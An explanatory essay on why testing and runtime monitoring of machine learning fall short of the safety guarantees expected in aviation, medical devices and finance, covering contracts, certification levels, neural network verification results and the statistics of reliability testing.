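# Why testing and runtime monitoring of machine learning fall short of safety guarantees in finance, medicine and transportation

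## What does a guarantee consist of in a regulated industry?

A safety guarantee is a promise, backed by evidence, that a system will behave in a stated way under stated conditions. Regulators of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices expect something close to one before a product whose failure could kill people goes into service. Bank supervisors expect a weaker version from banks that use models to lend or trade. All of these industries now use machine learning, a way of building software in which a computer works out the program's behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers support their claims about such software mainly through testing and runtime monitoring. Testing measures how often the software errs on a sample of cases. In runtime monitoring, a separate component checks the software's inputs, internal values or outputs and raises an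 alarm when something looks wrong. Both methods are useful, but they provide less than these industries have traditionally meant by a guarantee.

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when that risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting, so an airliner and the same aircraft in military use may face different limits. The tolerable level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the report equates to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

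### The contract

The core of a guarantee is a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs or surroundings for the guarantee to apply, and the postcondition states what will then be true of the system's output or effect. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the usual form: if a condition ψ is true and a system S runs, then S finishes in a state where a requirement φ is true. Computer scientists write this as {ψ} S {φ}. For a system that runs without finishing, such as an autopilot, φ must hold whenever ψ does.

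The contract guarantees nothing when its precondition ψ is false. The maker of a lift built for eight people promises nothing about its behaviour with twelve aboard, so a person or device has to check whether the precondition holds. A precise φ also defines misbehaviour, so that testers can mark a result as wrong and a monitor can check for specific violations. Goodloe calls a specification of this kind "actionable" and treats it as the feature that makes assurance possible.

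A contract that holds at delivery can fail later because parts wear out, sensors drift and somebody installs an update. Regulated industries therefore add corrective actions and continual verification. A corrective action is a response fixed in advance for a detected fault, such as switching to a backup, stopping, or handing over to a person. It is meant to bring the system into a safe state, a condition the system can reach and hold in which the risk is acceptable. A train standing still with its brakes on is usually in a safe state. An aircraft at cruising altitude has no equivalent, which is partly why aircraft carry so much duplicate equipment. Continual verification means checking throughout service, and after every change, that the system still meets its requirements.

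### The safety engineering process

Engineers arrive at such a contract by similar steps across industries. In the National Academies' sequence, a team starts with hazard analysis, in which it looks for conditions of the system that can lead to harm and for their causes. It then assesses risk by estimating the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, and decides where safeguards matter most. Next, it devises a mitigation for each risk and turns the mitigations into written safety requirements, including how to test each one. The team designs and builds the system only after completing these steps.

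The team then carries out verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its safety purpose. Maintenance and monitoring continue as long as the product is in use, and some sectors also require a certificate. Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm and testing and acceptance up the right.

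The process relies on two kinds of document. A trace links each part of the design to the requirement behind it, so a reviewer can ask whether the system does what it should and whether it does anything else. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How severity sets the rigour

Not every component needs the full process, and aviation has the most explicit scheme for deciding how much is enough. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes by their effect and sets a maximum probability for each. The class also determines the development assurance level, a grade from A to E for the rigour required of a component. For software, the main guidelines are DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. Under the FAA's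 *AC 20-115D* (2017), a developer should satisfy every DO-178C objective for the software's level. The counts in the last column come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for this work.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
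| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less, with no calculation required | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

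The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. As the FAA recounts, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all such faults together. Since it was impractical to add up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling equally among them:

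10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure is therefore a limit for one type of failure, not a forecast for the whole aircraft. It rests on rough estimates, and the FAA does not rely on a calculation alone. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a computed probability below one in a billion is not enough to justify the design. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

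*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report from a joint project of aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA, explains that aircraft safety assessments treat software in purely qualitative terms and assign it no failure rate. The assumption is that a sufficiently rigorous development process gives enough confidence that no design error will contribute to a hazard. At level A, the process includes tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition within each decision, takes each of its possible outcomes. The evidence concerns how the team worked, and it depends on being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement.

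Fault detection, by contrast, is part of the failure-rate calculation. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it occurs, such as the failure of a backup while the main unit still works. If the backup is dead, unnoticed, one time in a thousand, the main unit may fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the combined failure rate within 10⁻⁹ per hour (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶). The chance that the backup is dead depends on how often it is checked. A part that fails four times per million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours has a probability of about 4 in 1,000 of being dead at the end of the interval, which exceeds the FAA's usual limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would just meet the limit.

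The alarm must also meet a standard. Where a failure without a warning would be catastrophic, the probability of the failure and the missing warning occurring together must stay within the one-in-a-billion limit. The manufacturer should also assess false alarms. It may count on the pilots to respond only if they will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time. The FAA does not ask for a probability of pilot error because it considers such estimates infeasible at present.

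These obligations continue after certification. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, adds maintenance tasks to the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness limitations if the safety assessment shows they are necessary. Before then, inspections for significant latent failures were industry practice but not required by regulation. Any later modification requires, at a minimum, a review of how it affects the original assessment.

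Other industries grade their systems similarly. A widely used family of industrial standards defines safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4.

### A worked example: the pain pump

An infusion pump, which feeds fluid or medicine into a patient's body at a controlled rate, is a simple example. A patient-controlled pump, or pain pump, delivers a painkiller and gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. If the painkiller is an opioid, the most serious hazard is an overdose, which can stop the patient's breathing. Air in the line and a blocked tube are also hazards.

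The precondition might be that the reservoir holds the drug and concentration the nurse entered, the pump has passed its self-test at power-on, the tube is full of fluid, and the prescribed dose is within the hard limit in the drug library, a table of permitted doses. The postcondition is that the pump delivers the prescribed rate to within a stated tolerance, say 5 percent, and never exceeds the hourly maximum, however often the patient presses the button. An ordinary pump cannot check what is in the reservoir, so the hospital's procedures must ensure that the drug and concentration match what the nurse entered.

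The *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, a published specification for a pump of this type, lists exception cases for fault detection, including a failed self-test, an internal electronic failure, overheating, a blockage upstream or downstream of the pump, and air in the line. A flow that is too high triggers an alarm and one that is too low triggers a warning, which fits the order of the hazards. Such detection is common enough that the regulatory definition of an infusion pump, reproduced in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Assurance Case Report*, mentions it.

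When a fault in a pump delivering a painkiller threatens an overdose, a suitable response is to stop the motor and sound the alarm until a nurse comes. The stopped pump is in a safe state because the patient receives no more of the drug, though they may be in pain. The same response could be deadly if the pump were delivering a drug that keeps up blood pressure. Engineers therefore have to consider how a device will be used when they choose its safe state.

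A team can verify all this by turning the hazards into tests. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania set out pump hazards and safety requirements in ordinary language in the *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009). They used it to build formal models, which describe mathematically how a pump should behave, and planned to generate tests from the models later and run them on real pumps. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes a joint project to give manufacturers reference specifications that they can adapt for the same purpose. The manufacturer then assembles a safety case. This needs a claim, an argument and supporting evidence, according to *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The claim might be that no blocked tube goes unnoticed for more than a minute,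 and the evidence might be bench tests with blocked tubes.

Once an infusion pump is in service, it repeats its self-test every time it starts. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies* asks hospital engineers to act promptly on recalls, watch their pumps for recurring problems and report failures that may have caused serious harm.

Pumps still have faults. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* records about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009, although a report does not prove that the pump caused the event. The FDA (2014) listed software error messages, battery failure, over-infusion and alarm failure among the most frequent problems. The agency believed that better design verification and validation could have prevented many of the injuries, a judgment it could make because the pumps' intended behavior was known.

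### Looser guarantees in finance

Finance has counterparts to most of these parts. A position limit caps how much of an asset a trader or fund may hold. It acts as a postcondition on a trading program because the holding must stay under the cap whatever the program decides. A trading halt, which an exchange imposes when prices move by more than a preset amount, is a corrective action. Model validation, which critically reviews whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, serves as verification, and banks repeat it while a model is in use.

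But finance guards mainly against loss and unfair treatment, so its "guarantee" is looser. A lender expects some borrowers to default and holds capital to cover the losses, so a credit model that misjudges some applicants is working normally. Supervisors care whether the bank understands those errors and can absorb them, and whether they fall unfairly on some customers. They do not require that fewer than one loan in a billion be wrongly refused. Even the safe state is only relatively safe, since a trading halt may calm a market but leave investors unable to sell.

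### Where a learned model differs

In the most common form of machine learning, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to reduce its errors on these examples. The developers hold back some of the labelled data to test the model on cases it has not seen. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That is far higher than one in a billion, although an error per photograph is not the same as a failure per flight hour, and many errors do no harm.

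A model's test results apply only to data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It often arises when, for example, a hospital serving military veterans or a rural population adopts an imaging model trained on data from a university hospital's patients. To limit the problem, developers declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. For most learned systems, this domain is the closest equivalent to a precondition.

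A machine learning system usually has three gaps that the pain pump does not. First, its contract describes the domain loosely and often has only a large set of labelled examples in place of a postcondition, which leaves open what can be stated and proved about inputs outside that set. Second, corrective action is harder. A sensor can detect the rise in pressure from a blocked tube, but a model that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may give no sign of the error, and even after an alarm there may be no safe state within reach. Third, continual verification is harder because the correct answers used in testing are often missing or late once the model is in use, and retraining produces new parameters to which the old test results no longer apply.

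## Can preconditions and postconditions be stated and proved for a learned model?

Preconditions and postconditions can be stated and proved for some small learned models. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, which are learned models built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each network had 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It took five inputs (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and produced a score for each of five advisories. The system issued the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft may stay on course, and the other four are instructions to turn.

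Engineers can write contracts for these networks because every input is a physical quantity. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Written as {ψ} S {φ}, its precondition ψ limits each input to a range in which the distance is short and the angles and speeds put the two aircraft on course to collide. The postcondition φ is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. Sensors on the aircraft measure every quantity in ψ, so their readings show when the contract applies.

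A lender could do something similar for a credit model with named inputs such as income and debt. It might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if the other inputs stay the same.

### How a verifier checks the contract

A verifier is a program that searches for an input that satisfies the precondition ψ but produces an output that violates the postcondition φ. If it proves that no such counterexample exists, the contract holds for every input that satisfies ψ, including those that testing would not have sampled.

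The search for a counterexample is hard because the network's units can be on or off in so many combinations. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and a standard algorithm can quickly check whether a counterexample exists. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and no known method solves every problem of that kind quickly.

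Verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once. They work out a range for each unit's value and split the problem only where the ranges are too wide to settle it. Consider a network with one input x and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Suppose the contract says that if x is between −1 and 1, the output is at most 1. A verifier could prove this as follows:

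1. Bound the output. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the contract, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which no single x can cause.
2. Split on the state of the unit that computes max(0, x). If it is on, x is positive, the other unit gives 0, and the output is at most 1. If it is off, x is zero or negative, this unit gives 0, and the output is again at most 1.
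3. Combine the cases. They cover every allowed x and neither contains a counterexample, so the contract holds.

On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting any case that its bounds do not settle. Some tools split the range of an input instead of the state of a unit. Reluplex delayed splitting as long as possible, and in the experiments reported for it, the search could ignore many of the units.

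The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but the task is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which research teams run their verifiers on common problems. The ACAS Xu part pairs ten properties with the 45 networks to make 186 cases, each with a limit of about two minutes. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

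So a quarter of the checks failed. The networks were early prototypes, and each counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine that testing might never have produced. The 139 proofs are also limited, because ten properties do not determine the right advisory in every encounter, and a proof about the network assumes that the sensors report correctly. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so Ladner and colleagues caution that a result very close to a boundary can change with the details of the calculation.

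### Why perception has no such contract

A camera supplies brightness values, and nobody can write "there is a pedestrian" as a condition on those values. Pedestrians differ in size, clothing and posture, and a van may half hide them. If we could list the pixel patterns that count as a pedestrian, we would have little need to train a network. The National Academies describe the same difficulty in specifying that an image contains a car, and conclude that verification has to rely on testing.

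Developers therefore use labelled examples as the specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". The National Academies make a formal finding (3-4) that engineers need to specify a learned component by how much training data it needs and how that data must vary. They propose that a team first divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, the team collects some data, plots how accuracy rises with the number of examples, sets an accuracy target and estimates how much data is needed to reach it. A separate team writes its own data requirements for verification, and close agreement between the two sets of requirements suggests that they are sound.

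A dataset is a much weaker specification than a contract, because it fixes the right answer only for the examples in it. One common image format has 150,528 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. The National Academies conclude that a specification by data "will always be incomplete". Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two known examples should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not behave this way. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that if two people label the same image differently, some error remains however well the developers train the model.

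The National Academies concluded in Finding 3-8 that today's machine learning components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems. Their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events, so nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all the conditions they meet. Training usually minimises the average error. If one situation makes up one in a thousand examples, a model can fail on every instance of it and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The committee proposes redesigning components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain, with stricter targets for scenarios in which errors do more harm. This judgment about current practice fits perception systems better than networks like those in ACAS Xu, where a proof covers rare and common inputs equally.

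Even for a tiny network, a box of numbers is sometimes a poor substitute for a concept. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses networks that recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. Under the contract, the network must classify every point in the box the same way as the original sentence. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. If a patient words a question in a new way, it may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

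### Learned parameters cannot be traced to requirements

Learned models pose a further difficulty in aviation because DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code and its tests. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why a learned model's parameters cannot be traced directly to requirements. Different groups of parameters matter for different inputs, and no engineer chose a particular parameter to meet a particular requirement. A developer would have to trace the training data to the requirements instead. The values in the intermediate layers also usually have no meaning that a reviewer could match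 to a requirement.

To get around the problem, Durand and colleagues, who work on autonomous flight, propose treating the model as a black box, much as engineers treat a piece of hardware, and estimating how often it fails across its domain. The developer would keep full records of the finished model and of the data used to certify it, and conventional software would limit and monitor its outputs. This produces evidence of performance, which matters most to passengers. It does less to show that the software does nothing beyond its requirements, which is the other purpose of tracing, because a sample of the domain can easily miss a behaviour that only an unusual input triggers.

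### What local robustness promises

Most proofs about image classifiers concern a more modest property called local robustness. Take a classifier N, an image x₀ that it labels correctly and a small number ε. N is locally robust at x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε.

This is a proper contract, with the precondition that the image lies within ε of x₀ and the postcondition that the label stays the same. It rules out a real weakness, since attackers can often alter a network's answer with changes too small for a person to notice. Sensor noise can have a similar effect.

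This guarantee is hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent when ε is 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A comparable network trained for an ε of 8 steps labels only 57.2 percent correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 percent.

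Even 8 steps is far too little to cover weather. Dimming a photograph by a tenth lowers a white pixel by about 25 steps, and fog or snow can change an image much more. Raising ε enough to include thick fog would also include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared, and for those the label ought to change. The property treats all changes of the same size alike, even though their cause matters to a driver. Proofs about camera movement can be similarly narrow. One set of problems in the competition considers displacements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases.

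Local robustness also gives no assurance about new kinds of object, because it starts from an image with a known label. The National Academies stress that many systems work in "open worlds", where they encounter unfamiliar vehicles or diseases even inside their stated domain. A network can give an unfamiliar vehicle the same wrong label across all similar images, so running a verifier on each new image in service would show that the label is stable but not that it is right.

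A better way to bring weather into a precondition is to put a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator turns a few numbers, such as the strength of a distortion, into a modified image, and the precondition limits those numbers instead of the pixels. The National Academies call this line of work promising. In the 2026 competition, several tools settled all 72 cases of this kind for a classifier of slanted handwritten digits, proving 64 of them. In another set, the generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The tools proved 59 of 60 statements about how the steering network responds. These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so testing has to check whether real fog looks like the generated fog.

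### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a small drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
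| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sorting small images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying ordinary photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 of its cases. Some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units in the same state and few for the tool to split. The small transformer was harder, although its designers had cut down its layers to make verification feasible, and it classifies only about 60 percent of images correctly. In the traffic sign benchmark, which matters most for road transport, no tool proved any case, and the winner found counterexamples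 to 36 of the 45.

The National Academies, drawing on the 2023 competition, judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The VGG-16 result weakens that judgment if size means the number of parameters, but not if it means the range of situations a proof covers. Its 18 proofs cover only images close to 18 photographs, which leaves out nearly everything a vehicle will see. Many deployed networks are also much larger than VGG-16. Bensalem and colleagues estimate that modern networks have millions or billions of units, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to the large models behind chatbots.

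The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 edition ranked thirteen. The leading approach in 2026 was still to bound and split, which suggests gradual improvement rather than a new proof method.

### Have AI-written proofs changed this?

With AI programming assistants, a small team can now build a competitive verifier. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track and received no penalties for wrong answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 and builds on a long series of research papers by a much larger group. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its creators think one of its search routines may be new.

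The field still lags behind mathematics in checking its results. A mathematician can run an AI-written proof through a separate program that confirms each step. The competition does not yet require verifiers to supply such a proof, although Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but confirming that none exists is much harder. The organisers usually learn that a claim of this kind is wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A late programming error caused 955 of these answers, all from one tool. On the small transformer, one entrant reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the overall winner. That set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it is poorly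 suited to revealing false proofs.

AI may well overcome these problems, since building faster verifiers and checkable proofs is a well-defined task, and AI has improved quickly at such tasks. Deciding which property to prove is a separate problem. A mathematician who asks an AI system for a proof already has a precise statement to prove, but pedestrian detection lacks one. The problem arises even with ACAS Xu, for which the competition added 50 cases about monotonicity in 2026. Monotonicity roughly means that an output should move in only one direction as an input rises. Five tools settled nearly all of the cases, and every answer was a counterexample. A verifier cannot determine whether the networks are at fault or the requirement should not have been imposed. An AI system could suggest better requirements, but a person would still have to judge whether they capture what safety requires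 in that setting.

### Deriving the precondition from data

Several researchers accept that nobody can write a complete contract for perception and try to recover part of one. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) starts with the precondition. Experts usually write the operational design domain by hand. They can often give a range for each quantity, such as altitude or visibility, but struggle to describe how the quantities constrain one another, for example how a safe landing speed depends on the weather.

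Their method builds the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded point xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines these into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A new condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. For example, if two recorded points contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which passes a threshold of 0.6. The developers set the threshold using separate data and a stated limit on how often it may wrongly exclude valid conditions. If they also have examples from outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until all those examples score well below the threshold.

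The result is a precise precondition that does not depend on the order of the data and that a monitor could check during use. It is stated in terms of measured quantities such as speed and visibility, so it does not describe what a camera might see. It also provides no postcondition, and a model can still be wrong in conditions that closely resemble the recorded ones.

### Moving the contract to the whole system

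A postcondition is easier to state for a whole system than for its perception component. "The aircraft stops before the restricted area" refers to positions and speeds, even if detecting the edge of that area requires a camera and a learned model. Designers can then ask how often the model can be allowed to be wrong.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets a limit on missed signs for a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a No Entry sign. The pilots are the main safeguard, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis gave missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign because an average flight passes two signs. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if enough of them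 contain a detection.

Suppose the system must detect the sign in at least six of 12 images, and the network misses it in 12 percent of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more misses would be about 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the target, so even a mediocre classifier would be good enough. But the 12 images come from the same few seconds and share the same glare, fog or dirt on the sign. If one cause spoils all of them, the chance that the system misses the sign could approach 12 percent, more than 700 times as high.

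The probability itself needs care. As Pai explains, a model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic and only the arrival of inputs is random. Its probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which the model's answer is incorrect.

Bensalem and colleagues use the same quantity. They argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components, and recommend statistical guarantees that engineers would extend from the component to the whole system. The contract then becomes a claim that, if inputs arrive in the assumed proportions, the model errs no more often than a stated rate. Developers can state this claim for a pedestrian detector, but to support it they must know how often each kind of situation occurs and collect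 enough correctly labelled cases to estimate the error rate.

### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would have developers of AI systems supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability rather than a certainty.

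A world model addresses the pedestrian problem because it can represent a pedestrian as an object with a position and a speed. A verifier can then work with the statement "the car does not touch a pedestrian". The difficulty is now in building the model, which has to describe how pedestrians behave and how the scene produces the camera's image. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols. Dickson argues that the physical world is too complex to model, and its current state too hard to measure, for proofs to give such guarantees against the threats that matter most.

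ACAS Xu partly supports both sides. Its proofs are useful because five numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft reasonably well, but few other settings are so simple. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can build an accurate enough model of a place like a busy street.

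## How much testing would a guarantee need?

When nobody can prove that a learned model meets its contract, its developers can make a statistical claim that its error rate is at or below a stated limit. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how low that limit is, and a short calculation gives the minimum.

### The basic bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

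(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would produce no failures in n trials less than 5 percent of the time. After a thousand trials without a failure, the tester can claim a rate of at most about 3 failures per 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The formula also works for a system that runs continuously, with n counted in hours.

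Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ shows that a test would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 342 years.

The test must run longer if failures occur. If the true failure rate would produce an average of m failures over the whole test, the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m), which falls to 5 percent when m is 4.74. A test with one failure must therefore last 4.74 billion hours.

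| Failures during the test | Hours needed (billions) | Years on a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 342,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 541,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 718,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 885,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.9 million |

These figures assume that nobody changes the system after a failure. A system that only just meets the limit would be unlikely to pass, because it would average three failures in three billion hours and have a 5 percent chance of none. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

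The bound also depends on how testers choose and score the trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as those in the record. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Its record may show no failures because no earlier user sent that combination, yet it will fail for a new customer whose equipment occasionally does. Distribution shift violates the same condition. Ladkin and Littlewood also require testers to detect every failure, which is hard for perception systems. If a car overlooks a pedestrian who happens to stay on the pavement, the driving record may contain no sign of the error.

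### Debugging trends and redundant versions

Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before they considered machine learning. In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways around it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected both.

In a reliability-growth model, engineers test a program, fix each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls. They then extend the trend to predict the final version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this to an experimental program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and 0.08 percent after the sixth. They set a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, which is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would be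 so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the predicted time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

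The other approach was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours, and only the individual versions need testing.

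The calculation is wrong if the versions make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli show that the probability of a joint failure is part of the formula for system failure, so engineers must measure it as precisely as the failure rate of the system itself. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

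Experiments give good reason to expect shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's two explanations are that programmers make similar errors and that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The second probably applies to learned models too, since a pedestrian in thick fog is hard for any camera-based detector to see. Redundancy usually still improves reliability, but testing cannot establish how much it helps at these extreme levels.

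*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a system has run for t hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t hours. This assumes that every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, which makes the chance of surviving s more hours t/(t + s). A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that a system will run for the next century without failing.

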